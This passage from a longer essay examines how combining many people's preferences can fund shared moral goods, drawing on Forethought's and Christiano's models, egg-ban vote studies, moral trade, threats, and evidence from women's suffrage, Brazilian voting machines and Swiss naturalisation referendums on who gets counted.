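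In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagined a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares as much about their own welfare as about the welfare of all the peasants put together. Welfare is the logarithm of income, so a coin does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so they value giving a coin away only a hundredth as much as keeping it. If a tax takes one coin from every noble, the peasants get a thousand coins, which each noble values ten times as much as the coin they lose. Nobles who would never give to the peasants on their own will therefore all vote for the tax.

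The peasants gain less from each further coin as they get richer. The nobles would slightly prefer even a 90% income tax, with the revenue shared equally, to no tax. Their favorite rate would be about 45%, which would multiply a peasant's income by five and a half but still leave each noble with about a thousand times as much as a peasant. So the nobles' preferences support making the peasants much better off, but not anything close to equality.

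Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to a future society in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. They value their own private project a thousand times as much as the shared good, and care nothing for other people's private projects. If a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person, the payoffs are as follows:

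| One person's choice | Nobody else contributes | Everyone else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Private project | 1,000 | 1,000,999 |
| Shared good | 1 | 1,000,000 |

If they all switch from private projects to the shared good, each person's payoff rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, even if no one becomes less selfish.

### Getting people to pay

In the same table, each person gets 999 more by keeping their galaxy for a private project, whatever the others do, so they might not switch. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with 1,000.

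One possible solution is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. A single refusal stops it if everyone has to sign, but if 90% is enough, people may refuse in the hope that others will reach the threshold without them. Forethought modelled a contract of this kind for 1,000 people who value a dollar of the shared good 1% as much as a dollar for themselves, and found that it would take effect about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much, the chance was 0.001%, although each signer would have received $900 of benefit for $1. Someone who expected to be offered such a contract might try to stop caring about the shared good, so that the organisers would leave them out and get others to pay for it.

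Forethought also considers people who treat their own choice as evidence of what others who reason like them will choose, perhaps in distant parts of the universe. These people can't expect to keep their money while the others give, so they have no reason to free ride. But this argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the others' decisions match theirs.

Forethought thinks taxation is the best approach for now, even though it makes people pay for aims they don't share. A minority may also pay for the majority's causes while its own get no funding. Christiano accepts that purely selfish people would lose from redistribution. The Pareto principle therefore supports the tax only if everyone cares at least a little about the aim.

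Governments may need to coordinate too. Christiano imagines that people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their country and the world. If each country decided alone, it might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, and a small country would send much less, because it has little effect on world poverty. Yet everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. Actual foreign aid doesn't fit this pattern well. Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden give a much larger share of national income than the United States does, so their voters must care about something besides their country's effect on world poverty, such as duty or national pride.

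### When coordination changes little

The argument depends on people spending more on a shared aim when each dollar they give up buys more of it. Some people may instead give a fixed share of their budget, say 5%, however much good it does. Forethought notes that people rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities are far more effective than they had thought. This could mean that they value making a contribution more than what it achieves. If so, they wouldn't give more under a rule that multiplied the result.

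Who has the money also matters. In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. A person's utility is the square root of what they spend on basic needs, plus 0.025 for each dollar spent on a private project and 0.000000000005 for each dollar that anyone spends on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
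| One person with all the money | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone separately, with equal shares | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone together, with equal shares | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

People value a dollar of private spending 5 billion times as much as a dollar of shared spending, so the shared good needs more than 5 billion contributors to be worth funding. If 10 billion people each contribute a dollar, the combined spending is worth 0.05 to each of them, twice what their own dollar would be worth in a private project. A dictator spends nothing on the shared good because no one else matches the dictator's contributions.

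Spreading money widely can reduce spending on a shared good if people's private wants are limited. Suppose there are 100 units of money and nobody wants more than one for themselves. A dictator would keep one and spend 99 on the shared good. If ten people split the money and each met their own needs first, they would keep ten and spend 90 on the shared good.

### When the shared aim is bad

If enough people coordinate, they can pay for an enormous project that each of them cares about only slightly. How much people care then matters less than what they care about. Forethought warns that they might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions of space as nature reserves, which it considers worthless. The same arithmetic applies to cruel aims. If a million people each valued a galaxy of harsh punishment a thousandth as much as a private project, paying for it together would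 also give each of them a thousandfold gain. The condition n > p/s includes only the people who pay, so it leaves out the effects on the people they punish.

Forethought doesn't expect bad aims to outweigh the benefits of coordination, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That seems plausible for poverty relief, which few people oppose. It is less reassuring about punishment, since between 11% and 25% of the people in Althaus and colleagues' survey consistently supported creating a hell. Few of them would pay much to create one alone, but a joint rule would let them share the cost.

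People may also coordinate on a narrower aim than the one everyone shares. Suppose there are 10 billion people, and 1 billion of them are nationalists from the same country who value a dollar spent on their nation 100 times as much as a dollar spent on humanity. A nationalist gets ten times as much value from a joint fund with fellow nationalists as from one with the whole world. Foreigners would get nothing from the national fund, even though the nationalists care about them a little.

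### People vote for more decency than they buy

If many people care a little about a shared aim, we would expect them to vote for rules that are kinder than their own purchases. This often happens with farm animals. In 2018, 61% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) reports that only about 14% of the eggs Californians were consuming were cage-free. In Massachusetts, nearly 78% of voters approved a similar measure in 2016 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Mass. voters give overwhelming 'yes' to animal cruelty ballot, following trend*). A group opposing that measure said that 90% of shoppers bought conventional eggs (Feedstuffs, *Massachusetts animal welfare vote limits choices*). The gap extends beyond animal welfare. In 1976, Michigan's voters approved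 compulsory deposits on drink containers by 64% to 36%, although returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases.

Vukina and colleagues explain the gap with a version of the contribution condition. Suppose each dozen caged eggs that anyone buys bothers a person as much as losing c dollars. That person buys cage-free eggs only if c exceeds the price difference. If they and N other people buy caged eggs, a ban would prevent N + 1 purchases, so the person votes for it if (N + 1) times c exceeds the price difference. In California, cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen. Someone bothered by only one cent per dozen would keep buying caged eggs, but would gain from a ban if more than 136 other people bought them too. With millions of buyers, almost any concern is enough, so in this model a yes vote shows only that the voter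 cares at least slightly.

To test the model, the researchers combined votes, shop sales and census data for 18,837 voting precincts. On average, support for the ban was 47 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of egg sales. As the model predicts, the gap was larger where the price premium for cage-free eggs was higher, and smaller where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a sign that fewer people cared about the issue. But other explanations could account for these patterns. The researchers acknowledge that data from a single statewide vote can't show whether the gap grows with the number of people a ban covers, which is the model's central prediction.

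### Are the votes cheap talk?

A sceptic might say the votes reveal very little decency. One vote almost never decides a referendum, so people can vote for hen welfare and feel kind without expecting their own vote to raise egg prices. Economists call this expressive voting. Other possible explanations are that shoppers wrongly believe they already buy cage-free eggs, that voters want to fit in, or that many yes votes come from people who don't eat eggs.

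The economist Jayson Lusk and three colleagues tested several of these explanations with real food and money. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk describes how participants could buy a cookie with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one with conventional eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups of about five or fifty on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group, and chose again if the ban passed. About 80% of those who had chosen the cheaper cookie voted to ban it, so the gap between voting and buying doesn't arise just because buyers and voters are different people. Clearer labelling reduced the gap a little, but support for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases.

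Both expressive voting and the public-good explanation predict a larger gap in larger groups, where each vote is less likely to be decisive and a ban affects more purchases. The experiment instead found a larger gap in the small groups. This is evidence against both explanations, though perhaps not strong evidence, since even the large groups had only fifty people buying cookies, far fewer than a state with 40 million residents. That leaves Lusk with the possibility that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that they are more public-spirited when they vote than when they shop. If so, how humane their combined preferences look depends on whether we measure them by votes or by purchases.

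The participants had to live with the result. Depending on the conditions, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie before a ban bought nothing afterwards. Some may have voted for the ban without wanting to pay for it, while others may have thought giving up a cookie was worth it. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* summarises another study of attitudes to cage bans, in which people who knew more about how many animals live on factory farms wanted a bigger price cut before they would vote to remove a ban. This suggests that support for a ban depends partly on what people think it achieves, though answering a survey also costs nothing.

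Voters don't always choose the kinder-sounding option. In September 2022, 62.86% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to abolish factory farming within 25 years and apply the new standards to imports, according to Reuters' *Swiss reject initiative to ban factory farming* (2022). An opponent quoted in Food Ingredients First's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming to avert price crisis* (2022) predicted that a yes vote would raise the price of animal products by 20% to 40%. Naoki Peter, co-president of the campaign group Sentience Politics, says the public debate centred on whether existing law was strict enough. The Swiss government describes that law as among the strictest in the world on its *Factory Farming Initiative* page.

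A Swiss voter was no more likely than a Californian to cast the deciding vote, so if people voted only to feel kind, the Swiss proposal should have done better. The result is also hard to explain with the simplest public-good model, in which anyone who cares at all about farm animals votes yes. Many Swiss voters may have cared about animals but thought the law already protected them, or worried about how higher prices would affect poorer families. The gap between voting and buying is good evidence that purchases understate people's concern for animals, but it doesn't show that a majority will vote for every improvement.

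### Trading between different moral aims

People who don't share an aim can still help each other. In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines moral trade as an exchange after which both sides think that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. *Counterfactual Trust* (jefftk, 2014) gives an example in which one person is vegetarian and another gives part of their salary to poor people abroad. Neither thinks the other's cause is a duty. If the vegetarian agrees to donate and the donor agrees to give up meat, both may think the world has improved.

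Ord suggested in 2008 that charities campaigning for and against gun control could each redirect the same amount of spending to a cause they both support. If each side has $10 million and gives up $8 million, the balance between them might stay the same and $16 million would go to, say, fighting poverty. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this, and suggests some reasons. Each side may think its own dollars are more effective, and donors may give partly to show which side they are on. People may also hold some values sacred, and offering them money can make them less willing to compromise on those values.

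The gains from a moral trade between two people with linear preferences are also limited. In Forethought's example, one person fills a galaxy with pleasure and another fills one with freedom. Even if they could make both galaxies almost perfect by both standards, each would get only about twice as much of what they value. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. A moral public good can produce much larger gains, but only if people already share an aim.

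Moral traders also have to trust each other. The vegetarian needs to know that the donor will give up meat and wasn't going to do so anyway. More worryingly, once people know that others will pay them to stop doing something, they have a reason to start doing it.

### Threats

In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If Bob refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, he can do less good. Either way, he would think the world was better off if Alice had never been involved.

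A rule that ignores malicious preferences wouldn't stop Alice, because she only needs to know what Bob cares about and doesn't have to enjoy cruelty. Coordination can make the problem worse, because a large group with a shared aim is a more rewarding target. Forethought doubts that this would leave such a group worse off overall by its own standards, but thinks it could be bad for people who care more about preventing harm than about creating good things.

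If Bob always pays, Alice never has to carry out her threat, but people like Bob could lose most of their resources to people like Alice. If he refuses, she may carry it out so that others believe her next time. Bob could commit in advance to never paying, but this protects the animals only if Alice finds out and believes him before she commits herself.

Even if people rarely carry out their threats, the damage could cancel the gains from cooperation, because some harms may take far fewer resources to cause than any good that could make up for them. Suppose a society has 100 units of resources and uses 99 to do good worth 1 each and the last to carry out threats. If that last unit does harm worth 1, the total value is still 98. If it does harm worth 50, the total drops by about half, to 49. If it does harm worth 100, the total is −1, which is worse than if the society had no resources.

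How bad this is depends on one's values. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would put the harm far above 100. The same problem arises if there is a limit to how good a society can get but not to how bad. A law against threats would help, but Forethought isn't sure that groups with different values would all agree to an effective one, or that it would last. Those who gain most from making threats would have a reason to oppose it, and might demand something in return for their consent.

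## Who is counted, and with what weight

The animals that Alice threatened to mistreat had no part in her bargain with Bob, and they affected it only because Bob cared about them. Any rule for combining preferences puts some individuals in that position, because it counts only the preferences of a particular group.

Suppose the rule leaves out the tenth person in the ten-person case. The other nine all prefer Sacrifice, so it wins a vote by nine to none and a plain sum by 720 to 630. Leximin also selects it, because the worst-off person counted is at 80 under Sacrifice and 70 under Equal. The Pareto principle, which did not rank the two options when all ten counted, now requires Sacrifice.

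Outsiders can still benefit from members' sympathy. As in the earlier vote on giving together, the nine will choose Equal if they care just over a seventh as much about the tenth person's points as about their own. If a plain sum also includes the tenth person's level, caring 3.4% as much is enough. People who are counted need much less sympathy, though in a plain sum they may still need some.

### Three decisions before anyone votes

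Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants to act on a society's combined values must first decide who counts (standing), how to find out what they value (measurement), and how to combine the answers (aggregation). Baum discusses AI systems that would learn their values from people, as in CEV, but the same decisions arise in elections and markets.

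A society can vote on who may vote, but somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote. Women often gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in a 1959 referendum and accepted it by about two to one in 1971.

One natural proposal is to include everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on which options are available. A town's decision about where to build a school affects mainly the townspeople, but if the town could send the money abroad instead, the decision affects foreigners too. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything.

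How preferences are measured can change the result even when everyone agrees on who counts. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, but one that followed her views on how people should drive would save energy. Californians' votes and egg purchases differed in a similar way. A designer who chooses the measurement that gives the better result is relying on their own judgment of what is better.

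*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Marija Slavkovik (2025), similarly argues that combining people's views "merely relocates" the need for moral judgement to the design of the procedure. Even treating all participants alike is a moral choice. Friends may want to let the person whose birthday it is choose lunch, for example, and a hospital may want a doctor's opinion to count for more than a visitor's.

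There is still reason to consult people despite these arguments. Someone who decides only who counts and how to count them leaves a great deal for others to decide, and Baum accepts that designers who consult society impose less of their own ethics than designers who don't. But as the vote among the nine shows, the decision about who counts can determine what happens to a person before anyone expresses a preference.

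### Speaking for those who can't vote

About a quarter of all people are under 15, and elections exclude them. Baum thinks excluding them may do little harm as long as their parents are counted, since parents invest heavily in their children. Future generations have weaker protection. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin called it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. If so, people born in 2200 depend on how much today's voters care about them.

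Nobody knows how much weight people give to future gains and losses compared with present ones. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the estimated discount rates ran from −6% a year to infinity. At −6%, a loss a hundred years from now counts nearly 500 times as much as the same loss today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of the spread comes from asking about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from how the rates were measured.

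One could instead give outsiders standing and appoint representatives to speak for them. This raises the same questions, because someone has to choose the representatives. A farmer and an animal welfare inspector might both claim to know what a cow wants, though neither can ask it. Scientists can observe an animal's behaviour or scan its brain, but they still have to interpret the results.

Giving everyone full standing could also leave the present members with almost no influence. Future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, and Baum notes that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might deserve standing too and could be copied in huge numbers. Excluding such a population merely because it would win every vote would resemble apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority disenfranchised the black majority. A society could count someone's welfare without giving them a vote, as most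 societies do with infants, but if it simply added up welfare, the larger population could still outweigh everyone else. Baum points out that a utilitarian who ignores preferences must also decide whether to include future people, so this difficulty isn't unique to combining preferences.

### What happened when more people counted

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, looked for sudden changes in each state's trends once its suffrage law took effect. Legislators' voting shifted immediately, and local spending on public health rose sharply. The money paid for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide.

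The timing of the changes makes it less likely that the results came about because the states quicker to let women vote were becoming kinder or richer anyway. So does the fact that deaths fell only for infectious diseases that depend on hygiene. The children who survived still could not vote, but they benefited because the electorate now included more people who put child welfare first.

Kose, Kuka and Shenhav, in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, found that children who grew up under women's suffrage got more schooling. The gains were large for disadvantaged children, especially Black children and Southern white children. Earnings rose too, but not for Black people in the South, where most Black women still couldn't vote in practice.

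In Brazil, new voting machines had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted for state legislators by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, although 23% of adults couldn't read or write a simple note. Officials discarded a large share of the ballots because they were blank or contained errors. The government then introduced a voting machine, mainly to speed up counting. The machine had a telephone-style keypad, displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a wrong number.

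In the 1998 election, there were only enough machines for municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compares municipalities just above and just below this cutoff. About 78% of the votes cast just below it were valid, and the machines raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Turnout didn't change. The effect was larger where more adults were illiterate. There was no gap at the cutoff in 1994, when everybody used paper, or in 2002, when everybody used machines.

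To study policy, Fujiwara compared states. Those where most voters lived in large municipalities got most of the voting machines' effect in 1998, and the others got most of it in 2002. Health spending and birth outcomes improved faster in the first group after 1998 and in the second after 2002, a pattern few other explanations would predict. Fujiwara estimates that the machines raised state health spending by 34% over eight years. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms fell by half a percentage point, or about 7%. More educated mothers, who were more likely to have private care, saw no such change.

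These voters already had the legal right to vote and were turning up at the polls, so in Baum's terms they had standing, but the ballot measured their preferences badly. *Free or fair elections?* argues that the machines also prevented fraud during the count, while making it relatively more attractive to vote twice. Some of the change in policy might therefore come from cleaner counting rather than from poor people's votes. But Fujiwara found little sign that fraud explained the rise in valid votes, and the pattern by literacy also suggests that the machines were easier to use.

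In both countries, the new voters wanted something for their own families that also helped vulnerable children. New voters with hostile preferences could have made some people's lives worse.

### When a majority votes on newcomers

Immigrants who apply for Swiss citizenship can't vote on their own applications. Many Swiss municipalities used to decide these applications by referendum, and some sent voters a short description of each applicant before a secret ballot. From 2003, rulings by the Federal Court forced municipalities to transfer the decisions to elected councils.

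In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Hainmueller and Hangartner used this change to compare the two procedures. They found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once politicians were deciding, based on data from about 1,400 municipalities between 1991 and 2009. In a post for LSE, they add that councils rejected far fewer applicants from the most marginalised groups.

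Applicants had no vote under either system, and the citizens who had voted on applications also elected the councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute the increase in approvals under councils to accountability. A voter could reject a qualified applicant out of prejudice without consequence, but a council had to give formal reasons. Consistent with this explanation, the increase was larger where voters were more xenophobic and where people were more aware that a court might review the decision.

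Prejudice affected the referendums. Hainmueller and Hangartner found in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* that an applicant's country of origin mattered more than language skills, integration or economic credentials. Yet according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013), 88% of Swiss voters said in a 2008 poll that country of origin shouldn't count. Some may have given the answer that sounded respectable, and the poll covered the whole country, while only some municipalities had held referendums. People can also sincerely support a general principle and then vote against a particular applicant.

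Swiss voters had already approved a ban on discrimination based on origin when they adopted a new constitution in 1999, and the Federal Court relied on that constitution in its rulings. So the applicants' better treatment came partly from citizens' preferences, though from a different vote than the one on their applications. This gives some support to asking people for general rules rather than verdicts on individuals. It doesn't show that councils are always kinder than voters, since a council that could reject people without giving reasons might behave just as the voters did.

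### A minority that is always outvoted

Minorities who do have a vote can lose disproportionately often. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed estimating how much weight each respondent gave to features such as age, then averaging these weights to build a model for deciding new cases.

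*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) summarises Feffer's analysis of this method with Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton. They consider a majority and a minority, each with members who agree among themselves. Suppose 70% of people give a weight of 1 to saving passengers over pedestrians and 30% give it −1. The minority lowers the average from 1 to 0.4, but the average is still positive, so the car always saves the passengers.

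With several features, we can picture each group's weights as an arrow, and a wider angle between the arrows means more disagreement. The average lies between them, closer to the majority's arrow. If the dilemmas vary evenly in every direction, a 30% minority wins the following share of the cases in which the groups disagree:

| Angle between the groups' weights | Share of disagreements the minority wins |
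|---|---|
| 10° (nearly the same) | Just under 30% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 170° | 4% |
| 180° (exactly opposed) | 0% |

The minority therefore has the least influence when it disagrees most. If the majority lies, the minority can end up with no influence at all. When the majority is large enough and the groups' true views are close enough, it can exaggerate its answers so that the average exactly matches the majority's true weights, however the minority responds.

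Feffer considers picking one person at random and following that person's weights. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disagreements on average, and nobody could gain by lying, but people may not like having a stranger decide for them. The method would also give a sadist some chance of deciding. Cederborg's fanatics got their bargaining power from an imaginary lottery of this kind. Giving every minority a proportional share of influence helps people who want to be left alone, but also those who want to hurt others.

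Winning a proportional share of disagreements isn't always enough to protect a minority. Someone who wins 30% of them might win the trivial ones and lose the one that threatens their life. Feffer and colleagues give each person's weights the same overall size, so the average doesn't reflect when one group has far more at stake.

### How people outside the group got in

If existing members decide who counts, it can be hard to see how outsiders ever gain standing. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers an explanation in a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery and in later work. She argues that power distorts moral thinking, because people who benefit from others' obedience easily persuade themselves that it is just and rarely hear otherwise from those who obey. Both supporters and opponents of slavery quoted the Bible, and argument alone did not settle the question.

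On Anderson's account, moral views changed because people contested slavery in practice as well as in argument. They signed petitions, refused to buy slave-grown sugar, escaped and rebelled. By demanding their freedom, enslaved people made it harder to believe that they were content or incapable of governing themselves. In Jamaica, tens of thousands joined a revolt that began in December 1831, and Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833. The act gave £20 million in compensation to slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved, so Parliament was still far from weighing the two groups equally.

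The 1832 reform of parliamentary elections also contributed to abolition, because it widened the electorate and removed some of the slaveholders' allies from Parliament. It is also hard to tell how many people changed their minds about slavery and how many decided that keeping it had become too dangerous. But Anderson's account explains why comfortable people would start reflecting on a practice that benefits them, which a theory of quiet reflection does not.

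Anderson's view gives a reason to take challenges from people with less power more seriously, because these challenges can correct errors that holding power encourages. Protest alone isn't a sign of justice, since slaveholders protested against abolition too. The view offers less hope for farmed animals and future people, who need others to contest their treatment for them.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes a method for making moral progress that includes outsiders. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) describes it as an ideal conversation in which everyone who might be affected takes part, has the best available factual information, and treats the others as equals and with sympathy. Someone first raises a problem they want relief from. If the others agree that it is urgent, they propose and try out solutions until they find one that everyone affected would endorse.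 The change counts as progress if people would keep it through an indefinite series of further such conversations.

This would help the tenth person a lot. Under Sacrifice, they could raise their misery as a problem, and the other nine, if they felt real sympathy, would probably agree to move to Equal. But as with any veto, one refusal would leave the tenth person at level 1. Kitcher's answer depends on the sympathy condition, which most actual groups don't meet. The condition is also a humane value, so the method assumes part of what it is supposed to produce.

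### Can a procedure show that its result is progress?

Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can relate to a just result. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, the slices will probably be equal, and we know independently that equal slices are fair. Criminal trials also have an independent standard, that only the guilty should be convicted, but trials sometimes fail to meet it. Gambling has no independent standard, so any distribution of money that results from fair bets is fair.

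*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* asks whether Kitcher's conversation could resemble fair gambling, so that any outcome would be progress by definition. One difficulty is that women in a strongly patriarchal society may accept that education and public life are not for them, much as people in long deprivation limit their desires. No one would then raise the restriction as a problem. Kitcher recommends that societies periodically review such restrictions even if nobody complains. The article objects that this advice needs a standard from outside the procedure, because if progress is only what the conversation produces, a restriction that nobody in it sees as a problem does not need correcting.

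A defender could accept that conclusion and say that people have no duty to fix problems nobody has noticed. That seems too much to accept, because the women would be just as short of education whether or not they had learned to want it.

The article also asks why the procedure's results should matter. Rearranging a bookshelf isn't moral progress, even if everyone affected agrees to it after an ideal discussion. Kitcher answers that early humans cared about one another enough to live in groups, but not enough to avoid constant trouble, and that moral rules began as a way of dealing with that trouble. On this view, results matter because they serve the need the procedure was meant to meet. But a group could live together in peace, and so meet that need, while still treating outsiders terribly. The article leaves open whether a purely procedural view can succeed.

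Kitcher's way of finding the right procedure is also circular. He studies clear cases of progress, including abolition, feminism and the gay rights movements, and looks for what they had in common. Someone who thought abolition was a mistake would choose different cases and might find a different procedure. Baum notes a similar circularity in the claim that crowds make better moral choices than individuals, if "better" just means better according to the crowd.

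Inclusive discussion may still be good evidence of progress. The studies of women's suffrage and Brazilian voting machines give some reason to trust it, because children's health improved when more people's votes counted. But this improvement supports inclusive discussion only because it is better for fewer children to die and more babies to be born healthy, whatever voters want.
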